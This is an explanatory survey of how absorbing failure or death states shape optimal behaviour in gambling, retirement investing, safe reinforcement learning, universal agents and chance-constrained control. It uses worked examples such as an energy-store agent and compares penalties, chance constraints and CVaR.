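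Bold play may not be optimal when bets are limited. Suppose the target is 1, the gambler has 0.49 and no bet can exceed 0.3. A bold gambler who bets 0.3 and loses has 0.19 left, and three wins in a row bring that to 0.38, 0.68 and 0.98, still short of the target. A gambler who bets 0.29 and loses has 0.20 left, which three wins turn into 1. If wins are rare enough, the smaller first bet is better because the gambler needs one fewer win after losing it. Schweinsberg (2018), in *Improving on bold play when the gambler is restricted*, proves that bold play is suboptimal at all unfavourable odds if the limit is an irrational fraction of the target.

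A deadline can also encourage risk when the odds are good. *Optimally Investing to Reach a Bequest Goal* (Bayraktar and Young, 2016) studies an investor who wants to maximise the chance of leaving at least a chosen sum at death. With no spending and the table's market and hazard rate, this investor holds stock worth 2.4 times their wealth whenever that wealth is below the goal. The investor never goes broke but may die before reaching the goal, and so borrows to reach it sooner.

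### Attempts to stop the borrowing

Bayraktar and Young found that a retiree's best strategy stays the same when the goal is to minimize expected shortfall instead of the probability of ruin. Shortfall here means how far wealth falls below a chosen level at its lowest point during the retiree's life. The result surprised them because they had expected a penalty for the size of a loss to make the poor retiree more careful.

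This is because the formula for π(w) doesn't contain the level that counts as ruin. The same strategy therefore minimises the chance of falling to 0, to −10 and to every other level below the retiree's present wealth. Expected shortfall is the total of these chances over all levels below the chosen one, so the strategy minimises it too. It also minimises the expected value of any other penalty that grows as the retiree's lowest wealth falls.

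Bayraktar and Young then counted only wealth at death, so a retiree could go into debt and recover. To keep debt from growing forever, they also counted falling to a very low floor, such as −200, as ruin. A retiree already in debt now held even more stock than before, whether the objective was the probability of ruin at death or the expected shortfall at death.

*Minimizing the Probability of Lifetime Exponential Parisian Ruin* (Liang and Young, 2020) adds a grace period, so the investor fails only if wealth stays below zero for longer than a random time. Similarly, a homeowner may owe more than the house is worth for a while before having to declare bankruptcy. With this change, the investor also held more stock at negative wealth than under Young's original objective. The shorter the expected grace period, the more stock the indebted investor held.

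An endowment fund might care more about drawdown, a fall to some fraction of the highest value it has ever reached. In *Optimal Investment to Minimize the Probability of Drawdown*, Angoshtari, Bayraktar and Young (2015) found that a fund that never closes should have the same holding as for ruin, 2(c − rw)/(μ − r) when spending is constant. They had expected a different strategy, because the failure level rises with each new peak. When an investor may die first and the highest value so far is low enough, the best way to avoid a drawdown before death is to keep wealth from exceeding that value.

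Changing the penalty did not reduce the borrowing, so Bayraktar and Young restricted what the retiree may do. If they ban borrowing to invest, the retiree puts everything into stock when wealth is below 14.6, the old borrowing threshold, and follows the old formula above it. The ban does not make a retiree above the threshold more cautious, even though that retiree would have fewer options after a loss.

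Raising the interest rate on loans can lead the retiree to borrow more. As the rate approaches the stock's average return, the amount borrowed near zero wealth grows without limit if that return exceeds the hazard rate of death, as it does in the example (0.06 against 0.04). Each borrowed dollar earns less after interest, so the retiree needs more of them. If the return doesn't exceed the hazard rate, borrowing falls toward zero, because the retiree is likely enough to die before the money runs out.

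A complete ban on borrowing to buy stock avoids this problem, but it makes a retiree with almost no wealth willing to take bets that have no average gain. In the same example, the ruin probability under the ban is concave near zero wealth instead of convex, so a small fair bet would lower it.

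## Death as an absorbing state inside expected return

Maximising expected return lets an agent weigh a risk of death against reward, which a strict survival constraint or the goal of minimising ruin does not. The modeller only has to give the absorbing death state a value, −D, but the agent's behaviour near death then depends on that value.

### The penalty that stops the energy-store agent hunting

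Suppose that the energy-store agent hunts at every step until it dies. With γ = 0.9, its value at energy e satisfies

V(e) = 3 + 0.9[0.9V(e+1) + 0.1V(e−1)], with V(0) = −D

An agent that could never die would collect 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30. The risk of death reduces this by an amount that shrinks by a constant factor z with each extra unit of energy:

V(e) = 30 − (30 + D)zᵉ

Substituting this into the first equation gives 0.81z² − z + 0.09 = 0, and the root below 1 is about 0.098. The quantity zᵉ is the agent's chance of ever dying, with later deaths discounted. Without discounting, it would be (1/9)ᵉ, the ruin probability from the previous section.

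If death has a value of 0, hunting from energy 1 is worth about 27.1 and steady feeding is worth 10, so the agent hunts and accepts a 10 per cent risk of dying at once. The agent already loses its future rewards if it dies, but that loss is too small to keep it from hunting.

Each unit of D lowers the value of hunting from energy 1 by 0.098, so the agent stops hunting there only when D exceeds about 175. It then feeds steadily at energy 1 and hunts at every higher level, as it would under the strict constraint.

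| Discount factor | Value of steady feeding | Value of hunting from energy 1 if D = 0 | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 27.1 | 175 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 267 | 1,520 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 2,667 | 15,000 |

The penalty needed to keep the agent safe grows almost in proportion to the planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ). An agent that refuses to hunt at energy 1 gives up 2 units of reward at every step, a discounted total of 20 with γ = 0.9 and 200 with γ = 0.99. If it hunts, its chance of dying stays near one in nine, and it incurs the penalty only once. A penalty of 200 therefore keeps the agent safe with γ = 0.9 but not with γ = 0.99. A designer who raises γ without also raising the penalty could make a safe agent start risking death.

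This growth disappears if the agent is penalized for death at every later step instead of once. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) uses this convention. A failed agent stays in the failed state forever and receives a penalty of C per step, which is equivalent to a single penalty of D = C/(1 − γ). For the energy-store agent, the required C is 17.5 with γ = 0.9 and 15.2 with γ = 0.99.

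Adding C to the reward for every step the agent survives has the same effect on its choices. Several standard simulations of walking robots include such an "alive bonus". Thomas and colleagues removed the bonus from their test tasks because it built safety into the task reward.

### Safe value functions

In the example, every penalty above 175 leads to the same policy as a ban on risking death. Massiani and colleagues prove more generally that, under their assumptions, once the penalty exceeds some finite value, every optimal policy avoids failure and earns the highest return possible without failing. They call a value function safe if all its optimal policies do this.

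The proof compares states inside the viability kernel with states outside it. An agent inside the kernel can survive forever without incurring the penalty, so the value of its state has a lower bound that does not depend on the penalty. The theorem assumes that an agent outside the kernel fails within a fixed number of steps, H, so the penalty lowers the value of its state by at least γᴴ times the size of the penalty. If the penalty is large enough, leaving the kernel is always worse than staying in it. Raising the penalty further makes no difference to an agent in the kernel, because it never incurs the penalty.

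Thomas and colleagues work out how large a penalty is sufficient. Let every reward lie between r_min and r_max. An agent that takes an unsafe action collects at most r_max for H steps and then pays C forever, while a safe agent collects at least r_min forever. Multiplying both totals by 1 − γ shows that safety is better if

r_max(1 − γᴴ) − Cγᴴ < r_min

or, rearranged,

C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max

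With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, the penalty C must exceed 1.9 if an unsafe action leads to failure within 10 steps. If failure can take 100 steps, the threshold rises to about 38,000, because discounting shrinks such a distant penalty to almost nothing. A longer planning horizon can therefore also reduce the penalty needed.

Massiani and colleagues illustrate both effects with a robot at the edge of a shelf. The robot loses 1 unit of reward per unit of time until it reaches the far end, which takes 5 units of time. If it drives off the edge instead, it earns 1 unit during the fall and then breaks. With a planning horizon of 0.1, preventing the fall takes a penalty of about 4,400. With a horizon of 1, a penalty of 4.4 is enough, and the required penalty rises towards 6 as the horizon grows further.

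The robot's threshold stops at 6 because the robot can gain at most 6 by falling, 5 from avoiding a loss and 1 from the reward it collects on the way down. The energy-store agent's threshold has no such limit, because the agent gives up reward forever by staying safe at energy 1.

The required penalty also depends on what else the designer rewards. Massiani and colleagues simulated a satellite that had to reach a target orbit. When they rewarded it only for being in that orbit, any positive penalty for failure was enough. They then rewarded it for being near the right height at any speed, including speeds at which it could no longer avoid failure. This raised the required penalty to 111.

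### Where penalties fall short

The theorem does not apply if an agent can put off failure for as long as it likes. Suppose the earlier agent, which chooses the number of steps n it has left to live, earns 2 per step this way but could instead live forever on 1 per step. With γ = 0.9 and a death penalty of a million, n = 110 is already better than living forever, because discounting reduces the penalty to about 9.

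A penalty can also fail if the designer attaches it to the wrong actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) points out that if every action in some state is penalised, an optimal policy may still go there, however large the finite penalty. Rewards the agent collects earlier can make up for the penalty.

Massiani and colleagues prove their theorem only for deterministic systems, but they expect it to extend to random ones in which the agent can still be certain of surviving. The energy-store agent can be certain of this because steady feeding never kills it. Many models of random disturbance do not allow such certainty. Normally distributed noise, for example, has no upper limit, so a strong enough gust could knock a robot over from any position. Every policy then carries some risk of failure, whatever the penalty.

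Over an endless run, this risk usually makes failure certain. *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (2026) proves that a system whose safe states form a compact set has a positive chance of staying safe forever only if some of those states form a set that no disturbance can push it out of. This result does not apply to the version of the energy-store agent that can only hunt, because its energy can grow without limit.

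When every policy is risky, every policy's expected return includes part of the penalty, so increasing the penalty can keep steering the agent away from reward. Massiani and colleagues expect penalties to harm performance in this case. An infinite penalty would be no better. *The Weakest Link* (2026), a paper on training language models, explains that if no policy avoids the penalised states entirely, an infinite penalty gives every policy a value of minus infinity. The agent then has no basis for choosing, just as under a strict constraint with an empty kernel.

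A designer can still use a penalty to make failure as unlikely as possible. *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) derives a penalty large enough to do this in tasks that always end. It is the largest difference that a change of policy could make to total reward, divided by the smallest difference that such a change could make to the chance of failure. The penalty therefore becomes very large when the agent has little control over whether it fails.

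Nangue Tasse and colleagues also claim that any smaller penalty leads to unsafe behaviour. This cannot be true in general, because an agent with a large enough reward for reaching its goal will avoid danger even with no penalty.

Thomas and colleagues outline a similar result for agents whose safest actions still carry some risk. Suppose that dangerous actions lead to failure within 10 steps at least half the time, with rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99. Their formula gives a sufficient penalty C of about 1.2 if safe actions carry no risk, and 250 if they carry a 45 per cent risk of eventual failure. Above about 45.2 per cent, it gives no usable penalty, because safe and dangerous actions are then too similar.

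Entropy regularisation, a common training method, gives a learning agent extra reward for choosing its actions more randomly. *Viability of Future Actions* shows that such an agent gives every action some probability, including fatal ones, so a finite penalty can make death rare but cannot rule it out. With a large enough penalty, however, the agent's most likely action in each state is safe, and a designer can have the trained agent always take that action. In simulations, the extra reward also kept agents further from danger, because states further from danger offered more safe actions.

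Penalties are also a poor way to make an agent take a chosen amount of risk. Suppose the energy-store agent's owner would accept a 5 per cent chance of death when the agent starts from energy 1. With γ = 0.9 and D below 175, the agent hunts and has an 11 per cent chance of eventually dying. With D above 175, it never dies. At the threshold, it is indifferent between hunting and feeding steadily, so it has no reason to keep its risk at 5 per cent. Massiani and colleagues make the same point with a two-state example and conclude that penalties alone do not suit problems with a non-zero risk limit.

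Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, replace the penalty with a cap on the value of each action. Their agent estimates how much reward an action leads to and how far from failure the agent will stay afterwards. The second estimate sets the cap, so an action that leads to failure gets a low value however much reward it brings. In simulated control tasks, the trained agents almost never failed. But the method needs reward and distance from failure to be on a common scale, so the designer still has to decide how much reward a given distance from failure is worth.

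### Universal agents and missing probability

A model can contain a value for death that nobody deliberately chose. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, found one in AIXI, a theoretical agent that no real computer could run. AIXI considers every computable hypothesis about its environment and gives simpler ones more weight. Some of these hypotheses are programs that eventually stop making predictions, and no algorithm can identify all of them in advance. The probabilities AIXI gives to its possible next observations can therefore add up to less than 1.

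Martin and colleagues interpret the missing probability as the agent's chance of dying, because an agent that receives no further observations can take no further actions. They prove that AIXI values every policy exactly as it would if the missing probability led to an absorbing death state with a reward of 0. In both cases, the return stops changing after the agent's last observation.

This fixes the value of death at 0, but the designer can still choose the range of the other rewards. If those rewards are never negative, an agent that knows its environment will not take an action that is certain to kill it at once if a better one is available. If they are all negative, it will take such an action whenever it can.

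Adding the same constant to every reward does not change the best policy in a problem that never ends, but it can here, because the agent receives the constant only while it is alive. Suppose that death has a value of 0 and that the energy-store agent can kill itself at any time. With rewards of 1 and 3, it never does. If the designer subtracts 4 from both, steady feeding earns a reward of −3 and hunting earns −1, so each further step of life lowers the return and the best policy is to die immediately. Martin and colleagues suggest that designers might use this effect to make an AI system shut itself down before it became dangerous.

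The result about non-negative rewards covers only certain death, and an agent with such rewards may still risk dying. In an example from *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025), a safe action pays 1, and a risky action pays 2 but has an even chance of ending the run before it pays. Each reward counts half as much as the one before. Always taking the safe action is worth 1 and always taking the risky one is worth 2/3, so the agent chooses the safe action. If the risk of ending the run were below one in three, it would choose the risky one.

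Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that missing probability tends to match a real chance of death. They suggest it could equally represent ignorance about what comes next, in which case a cautious agent would assume the worst. If the lowest possible reward is 0, the worst case is a reward of 0 forever, and the agent behaves exactly as if it expected to die. But in their example the lowest reward is 1, so the worst case is a reward of 1 per step. This raises the value of the risky action from 2/3 to 4/3 and makes it the better choice.

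An agent that must learn about its environment faces another problem, because it never observes its own death. Suppose it starts out thinking that an action is equally likely to be safe or to kill it one time in ten. If it survives the action 20 times, it will put the probability that the action is dangerous at only 11 per cent.

Martin and colleagues prove that, as long as AIXI survives, its estimate of the risk it is running falls towards zero, whatever the true risk. A large penalty for death then helps little, because the agent multiplies it by a probability that is far too low. But an agent that avoids a dangerous action can go on believing that the action would kill it.

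### Terminal costs in active inference

A simulation by Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026), in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, shows how much the value assigned to death can affect behaviour. The agent lives on a grid of 25 squares with food sources in two opposite corners. It can store up to 30 units of energy, uses one per step and dies when it has none left. A meal provides 15 units, but either source may be empty, and the agent can find out only by going there.

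The agent follows active inference, a theory of behaviour that represents an agent's preferences as a probability distribution, with high probability for the states it prefers. The agent tries to minimise expected free energy, which is higher when it expects to end up in states it does not prefer or to make uninformative observations. In this distribution, Mylonas and Moreno-Bote gave death a probability of one in a million and all other states equal probability. They also had to choose a terminal penalty for death.

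The stated preference implies a particular terminal cost. A state with a probability of one in a million costs −ln(10⁻⁶), or about 13.8, per step. Death is absorbing, so the agent would pay this forever, and with γ = 0.99 the total is 13.8/0.01, or about 1,382. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote compared this value with two lower ones:

| Terminal cost | Probability of death that it implies | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
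| 0 | 1 | Prefers being nearly starved to being full |
| 100 | 0.37 | Survives and explores |
| About 1,382 | 0.000001 | Lives much longer but explores much less |

With a terminal cost of 0, death ends all further costs, so the agent has a reason to starve, like the agents with negative rewards that Martin and colleagues studied. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote used a terminal cost of 100 in their main experiments because the agent then both survived and explored. The stated preference of one in a million greatly exaggerates this agent's aversion to death.

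The terminal cost mattered mainly for agents that chose their actions partly at random. Agents that almost always took the action with the lowest expected cost behaved much the same at all three terminal costs. With the terminal cost at 100, the agents that chose most randomly lived for an average of 539 steps, while those that chose least randomly lived for an average of 4,883 steps, nearly all at a single food source.

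Mylonas and Moreno-Bote also tested an agent that maximises the variety of its future actions. Death has a value of 0 for this agent too, but it avoids death without needing a penalty because only a living agent has choices. It travelled between the two food sources more often than any of the active-inference agents, but lived only about as long as the more random of them.

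## Limits on the distribution of return: chance constraints and CVaR

The energy-store agent's owner could not get a 5 per cent risk of death by setting a penalty for dying, because the agent's risk jumps from zero to 11 per cent when the penalty drops below 175. The owner can instead set a 5 per cent limit directly and have the agent maximise expected return within it. This approach treats risk as a property of the distribution of outcomes a policy might produce. Its supporters argue that some risk is usually unavoidable, so a designer should say openly how much is acceptable.

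Ono, Williams and Blackmore (2014), in *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk*, argue for chance constraints using the example of a small automated aircraft that carries passengers from Provincetown, Massachusetts, to Bedford. The shortest route passes close to a storm and a no-fly zone. Keeping farther from them makes the flight longer and rarely removes the risk entirely, because a strong enough gust could still blow the aircraft off course. The passengers therefore have to accept some risk, and they set the limit at 0.001 per cent.

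Geibel and Wysotzki (2011), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, also object to penalties on moral grounds. For a chemical plant that might explode, the return measures yield, and they think it is inappropriate for the same number to include a penalty for an explosion that could kill people.

### Limits on failure and limits on return

For a run of N steps and a lowest acceptable return g, the chance constraints on failure and on return are, in that order:

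P(T ≤ N) ≤ δ

P(G < g) ≤ δ

*Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) uses the second form, with a discounted total of safety costs in place of return. In finance, value-at-risk (VaR) is the return that marks off the worst fraction δ of outcomes. *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2015) therefore uses "chance constraint" as another name for a limit on VaR. It leaves the constraint undiscounted because in many engineering applications a future threat matters as much as a present one.

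A policy can satisfy one of the two limits but not the other. Suppose that the energy-store agent starts at energy 1 and has three undiscounted steps. If it always feeds steadily, its return is 3. If it always hunts, it has a 10 per cent chance of dying on the first hunt, with a return of 3. Otherwise it has enough energy to reach the third hunt, and its return is 9 even if that hunt kills it. Always hunting therefore satisfies a constraint that forbids any return below 3, but it has a 10.9 per cent chance of killing the agent.

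### Each step or the whole mission

In *Solving Mission-Wide Chance-Constrained Optimal Control Using Dynamic Programming*, Wang and Gros (2022) call a limit on the risk at each step "stage-wise" and a limit on the risk over the whole run "mission-wide". Suppose a robot has a 1 per cent chance of hitting a wall at each of 100 steps and can carry on after a collision. If the collisions are independent, the chance of avoiding them all is 37 per cent, as calculated earlier, so the chance of at least one is about 63 per cent.

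Without independence, the mission risk can be anywhere from 1 to 100 per cent. It is 1 per cent if a single fault causes all the collisions, so that a run has either a hundred or none, and 100 per cent if no run has more than one collision. The stage-wise constraint permits both of these cases as well as the independent one.

Permanent failure changes the calculation, because an agent that died earlier is still dead at the last step. If a designer limits the chance of being dead at each step to 1 per cent, as judged from the start, then the chance of dying at any point in the mission is also at most 1 per cent. The 63 per cent applies to a permanent failure only if the 1 per cent is a hazard rate, meaning the chance of dying in the next step given survival so far. A designer who asks for "1 per cent per step" therefore has to say which one they mean.

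Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2023), in *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies*, consider a mission-wide limit generally more meaningful than stage-wise limits for runs of limited length. Engineers often use stage-wise limits for endless runs, where eventual failure is usually certain.

### Adding up the risks

Planners can safely replace a mission-wide constraint with stage-wise ones because of Boole's inequality:

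P(failure at any step) ≤ P(failure at step 1) + … + P(failure at step N)

A designer who wants a mission risk of at most 5 per cent over 100 steps can allow a risk of 0.05 per cent at each step. If the failures are independent, the mission risk is then 4.9 per cent, so the per-step limit is only slightly stricter than necessary. But if a single fault causes all the failures, the same runs fail at every step, and adding up the per-step risks counts each of those runs 100 times. The mission risk is then only 0.05 per cent, a hundredth of what the designer would accept.

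*Chance Constraint Tuning for Optimal Power Flow* (2020) describes the same problem in electricity grids, where operators must respect many limits at once. Giving each limit an equal share of the allowed risk is too cautious when some violations always occur together, or when only a few limits are ever in danger and the rest leave their shares unused. The paper's method instead adjusts a single safety margin until the probability of any violation matches the target. Ono and colleagues still split the total allowed risk among the limits, but unequally, so that a plan can take more risk where it is most useful.

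If the allowed risk is divided equally among the steps, a longer mission leaves less for each one. For a 50 per cent chance of a safe mission, this division requires each step to be safe with probability 99.5 per cent if there are 100 steps, and 99.995 per cent if there are 10,000. *Recursive Feasibility of Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Mission-Wide Probabilistic Constraints* (2021) points out that, whatever level of mission safety the designer wants, the per-step limits approach a ban on any risk as the mission gets longer.

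Adding up the chances of collision at each point on a path can overstate the risk even when the path is short, if the planner checks many points. If a robot has a 1 per cent chance of touching a wall at each of ten points, the sum is 10 per cent. Checking a thousand points on the same stretch, with the same chance at each, raises the sum to 1,000 per cent, which is useless as a limit on a probability. *Monte Carlo Motion Planning for Robot Trajectory Optimization Under Uncertainty* (2015) calls this method extremely conservative, though it errs on the safe side. Multiplying the chances of avoiding a collision at each point gives a lower estimate of the risk, but that estimate may be below the true risk.

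Schmid and colleagues measured the cost of this caution in a simulated vehicle whose cheapest positions were unsafe. They compared a planner that used the sum with one that calculated the mission risk exactly:

| Required probability of a safe run | Cost using the sum | Cost using the exact risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4,113 | 1,522 |
| 60% | 5,822 | 4,122 |

Penalising the sum can also lead a planner to choose the more dangerous of two policies. In another of their examples, one policy has a 10 per cent chance of failing at the first of three steps and staying failed, while another has a 20 per cent chance of failing at the last step. The sum is 0.3 for the first policy and 0.2 for the second, so the planner will choose the second if the policies are otherwise equal.

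### Turning a probability into an expected cost

If failure is absorbing, the chance constraint needs no approximation. Geibel and Wysotzki use the cost of 1 on entry into failure described earlier, whose undiscounted expected value is the probability of ever failing. This turns the chance constraint into a limit on an expected total, which the Bellman equation can handle. A planner can maximise E[G] − λP(failure), where λ is an undiscounted penalty for failure, and raise λ until the risk is within the limit.

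If the agent can recover from failure, the planner has to keep track of whether one has occurred. Schmid and colleagues do this by adding a state variable that equals 1 until the first failure and 0 from then on. The same method then works for any finite run. If there are finitely many states and actions, linear programming can also find the exact answer, as *Joint Chance Constrained Optimal Control via Linear Programming* shows.

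Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a limit on the probability of a collision is not equivalent to a limit on expected cumulative cost. The two limits differ when the cost depends only on the robot's present situation and action, and the extra variable removes the difference. Instead of adding that variable, they extended a training method to accept a limit on collision probability directly, and used it to train a humanoid robot and a small drone.

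### The energy-store agent with a 5 per cent limit

Suppose the agent starts at energy 1 with γ = 0.9 and its owner allows a 5 per cent chance of it ever dying. The best policy starts by tossing a fair coin. On heads, the agent hunts once, and if it survives, it never hunts at energy 1 again but keeps hunting at higher levels. On tails, it feeds steadily forever. Heads has a 10 per cent risk of death and an expected return of 25.7, while tails has no risk and returns 10. Overall, the risk is exactly 5 per cent and the expected return is 17.9.

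Schmid and colleagues prove that mixing two policies in this way is always enough to get the highest return possible under a single chance constraint. But the owner may not like the coin toss, because an agent that gets heads takes twice the risk the owner said was acceptable. Without the coin toss, the agent can't hunt at all, since even one hunt at energy 1 exceeds the limit, and its return falls to 10. The agent also has to remember that it has already taken its one risk. A later section covers what happens if it plans afresh.

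Setting a limit on risk still involves some weighing of death against return. In this example, allowing ten percentage points of risk adds 15.7 units of return, so an owner who permits some risk but forbids more acts as if death carried a penalty of about 157 units. Geibel and Wysotzki's objection to weighing explosions against yield therefore applies, in a weaker form, to their own method. However, every limit between 0 and 10 per cent implies the same penalty, so the agent could not have worked out how much risk to take from the penalty alone.

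The limit also applies to an average over many runs. Schmid and colleagues say their formulation suits tasks that repeatedly restart from the same state. Someone who runs a thousand energy-store agents can expect about fifty to die. An agent with only one life, or an owner with only one agent, can't rely on that average.

A chance constraint can encourage deliberate failure. In one of Schmid and colleagues' simulations, a fishery had to keep its stock above a critical level for 100 steps with 75 per cent probability. If the stock fell below that level, the best policy was to try to catch whatever was left, because the constraint did not penalise any further damage.

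*Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026) reports a similar effect in simulated control tasks. In the simplest task, under the standard constraint, the average control cost was 16.4 for safe runs and only 1.0 for unsafe runs, because the controller used its permitted failures to lower its average cost. To address this, the paper minimises cost over safe runs only, much as Kirk's rule counts only the rewards of runs that survive. The average cost of unsafe runs then rose to 6.9, while that of safe runs stayed about the same. The energy-store agent has no reason to fail deliberately, because its rewards are positive and end at death.

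### Three definitions of CVaR

A chance constraint on return limits how often bad outcomes occur but not how bad they are. CVaR averages the worst fraction α of outcomes, so it depends on how bad they are.

The agent that always hunts for three steps gets a return of 3 with probability 0.1 and 9 with probability 0.9. With α = 0.2, the worst fifth of outcomes is half 3s and half 9s, so CVaR is 6. For a continuous distribution, CVaR is the average of all outcomes at or below the VaR. That method fails here because the VaR is 9, so the average would include all the 9s and give 8.4.

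Chow and colleagues use a formula that Rockafellar and Uryasev published in 2000. Written for returns instead of costs, it is

CVaR_α(G) = max over ν of { ν − E[(ν − G)⁺]/α }

Here ν is a target, and (ν − G)⁺ is the amount by which the return falls short of it, or 0 if it does not. With a target of 9, the average shortfall is 0.1 × 6 = 0.6, and the formula gives 9 − 0.6/0.2 = 6. A target of 6 gives 4.5 and a target of 3 gives 3, so 9 is the best of the three. The VaR is always a best target. The formula is useful for computation because, for any fixed target, it contains only an ordinary expected value.

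*On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (Godbout and Durand, 2025) also defines CVaR by changing the probabilities of the outcomes. CVaR is the lowest average return that reweighting can produce if no probability is multiplied by more than 1/α. With α = 0.2, the probability of returning 3 can rise fivefold, from 0.1 to 0.5, which leaves 0.5 on 9 and again gives an average of 6. With α = 1, no probability can change, so CVaR is the expected return. As α approaches 0, all the weight can move to the worst outcome.

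To see how CVaR differs from a chance constraint, suppose that the agent always hunts for ten steps instead of three. It then has a 10.9 per cent chance of returning less than 10. Fining the owner 1,000 when the agent dies at the first step does not change this probability, because those runs already returned less than 10, but it lowers CVaR at level 0.1 from 3 to −997.

Any policy whose CVaR at level α is at least g therefore has a return below g with probability at most α, so the CVaR constraint is stricter than the corresponding chance constraint.

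### How death enters a tail average

The worst return from always hunting for three steps is 3, the same as the certain return from always feeding steadily. The two policies therefore have the same CVaR at levels up to 0.1, and hunting has the higher CVaR at every level above that. Whatever the level, an agent that maximises CVaR has no reason to prefer steady feeding, even though hunting carries a 10.9 per cent risk of death.

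Over ten steps, an early death forfeits more return. Always feeding steadily returns 10, while always hunting returns 30 if the agent survives and 3 if the first hunt kills it. Steady feeding now has the higher CVaR, but only at levels below about 0.146. As runs get longer, this threshold approaches 1/6.

Steady feeding is not the best policy at any of these levels, however. An agent that feeds steadily for nine steps and hunts at the tenth returns 12 in every run:

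| Policy over ten steps | Chance of death | CVaR at 0.05 | CVaR at 0.2 | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always feed steadily | 0% | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Always hunt | 11.1% | 3 | 15.4 | 27.1 |
| Feed steadily nine times, then hunt | 10% | 12 | 12 | 12 |

The last policy always earns the same return, so even the most risk-averse criterion on return ranks it above feeding steadily throughout. But the agent dies one time in ten under this policy. Death affects a criterion on return only through the reward that the agent loses by dying, and an agent that dies at the last step loses none.

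Geibel and Wysotzki found a similar problem in a grid of 36 squares, where an agent earns a reward for reaching a goal and nothing if it first enters an error state. Every policy has the same worst outcome, so a worst-case criterion ranks safe and dangerous policies equally. Variance doesn't help either, because a policy that heads straight for the error states has no higher variance than one that heads straight for a goal.

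The designer can make CVaR account for death by subtracting a penalty from the return when the agent dies. In the three-step example, an agent that maximises expected return prefers always feeding steadily to always hunting only if the penalty exceeds about 50. With CVaR at level 0.2, a penalty of about 5.5 is enough, because deaths have more weight in the average and successful hunts have less.

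In *Constrained Risk-Averse Markov Decision Processes*, Ahmadi, Rosolia and colleagues (2021) simulated a planetary rover that received a penalty of 2 for each move and 10 for hitting an obstacle. They tested each plan 100 times on maps where some obstacles might have shifted. On the largest map, the rover hit an obstacle in 21 per cent of runs when it minimised the expected penalty, and in 5 per cent when it used CVaR at level 0.15. Their method applies CVaR at each step instead of once to the total, so the result is only indirect evidence about CVaR of return. The result also depends on the designer having penalised collisions.

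## Whether an absorbing failure state makes an agent cautious or reckless

An agent that maximises expected return is risk-neutral about return, but it can look cautious or reckless when a loss also moves it closer to a state it can never leave. The energy-store agent looks cautious because it does not hunt at energy 1 if the penalty for death is large enough. The retiree with little money borrows to buy stock, which looks reckless.

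### One agent with opposite attitudes

In *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States*, Chen (2026) produced both cautious and reckless behaviour in one simple model. An agent holds a stock of S units and fails permanently when the stock reaches 0 or less. At each step it can take a safe action, which changes the stock by a fixed amount, or a risky one, which may raise or lower it. The agent's reward is the change in the stock, and failure has a value of zero or less.

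Chen computed the best policy for 495 settings of these numbers, which fall into two main groups. In growth settings, both actions add to the stock on average and the risky one adds more. In decline settings, both reduce it and the risky one reduces it more. An agent that looked only at the next reward would therefore gamble in growth and play safe in decline. Near failure, the best policy does the opposite in both of Chen's main examples, which use a discount factor of γ = 0.95:

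| | Growth | Decline |
|---|---|---|
| Safe action | +1 | −16 |
| Risky action | +24 (65%) or −30 (35%) | +30 (40%) or −50 (60%) |
| Average of the risky action | +5.1 | −18 |
| Value of failure | −100 | −100,000 |
| Best policy near failure | Safe in the nearest 30 states | Risky in the nearest 16 states |

In the growth example, losing a gamble with a stock of 30 or less is fatal. The agent adds one unit at a time until it has 31 and only then starts gambling, so it never fails. An agent under a strict survival constraint would do the same.

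The value function is convex in these 30 states because each safe step brings the agent closer to the profitable gambles, and discounting makes the last few steps add the most value. An extra unit adds about 0.5 to the value at a stock of 1 and about 2 at a stock of 30. Farther from failure, the value function is broadly concave because each extra unit protects against longer and rarer runs of losses.

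Convexity usually goes with risk-seeking, and the agent does seek risk in small bets. It is cautious only about losses large enough to be fatal. With a stock of 15, for example, it would accept an extra fair bet to win or lose 5 units, which could not kill it.

In the decline example, the safe action causes failure from any stock of 16 or less, while a gamble has a 40 per cent chance of moving the agent 30 units away from failure. The agent will eventually fail whatever it does, but discounting gives a later failure less weight. Chen found that the agent gambled in the states nearest failure in all 69 decline settings. The value function in the main example rises in steps 16 units wide, with each rise smaller than the one before, and has no convex region.

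Both results depend on a heavy penalty for failure, which makes the agent cautious when it can avoid failure and makes it gamble when it can only delay it. If failure were worth 0 in the growth example, gambling once from a stock of 1 would be worth about 36, compared with 29 for climbing slowly to safety. If failure were worth 0 in the decline example, the agent would take the safe action and fail at once, because it would lose at least 16 units per step on average by staying alive.

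Chen also trained an agent that learned by trial and error without knowing the probabilities. Its estimated values correlated with the exact ones at 0.98 in growth and 1.00 in decline.

### The ratio of losses to gains

Chen compares this behaviour with prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose under risk. In that theory, people weigh a loss about 2.25 times as heavily as an equal gain, avoid risk when they stand to gain, and seek it when they stand to lose. Chen shows that similar patterns can be optimal for an agent with no such preferences, but does not claim to explain human behaviour.

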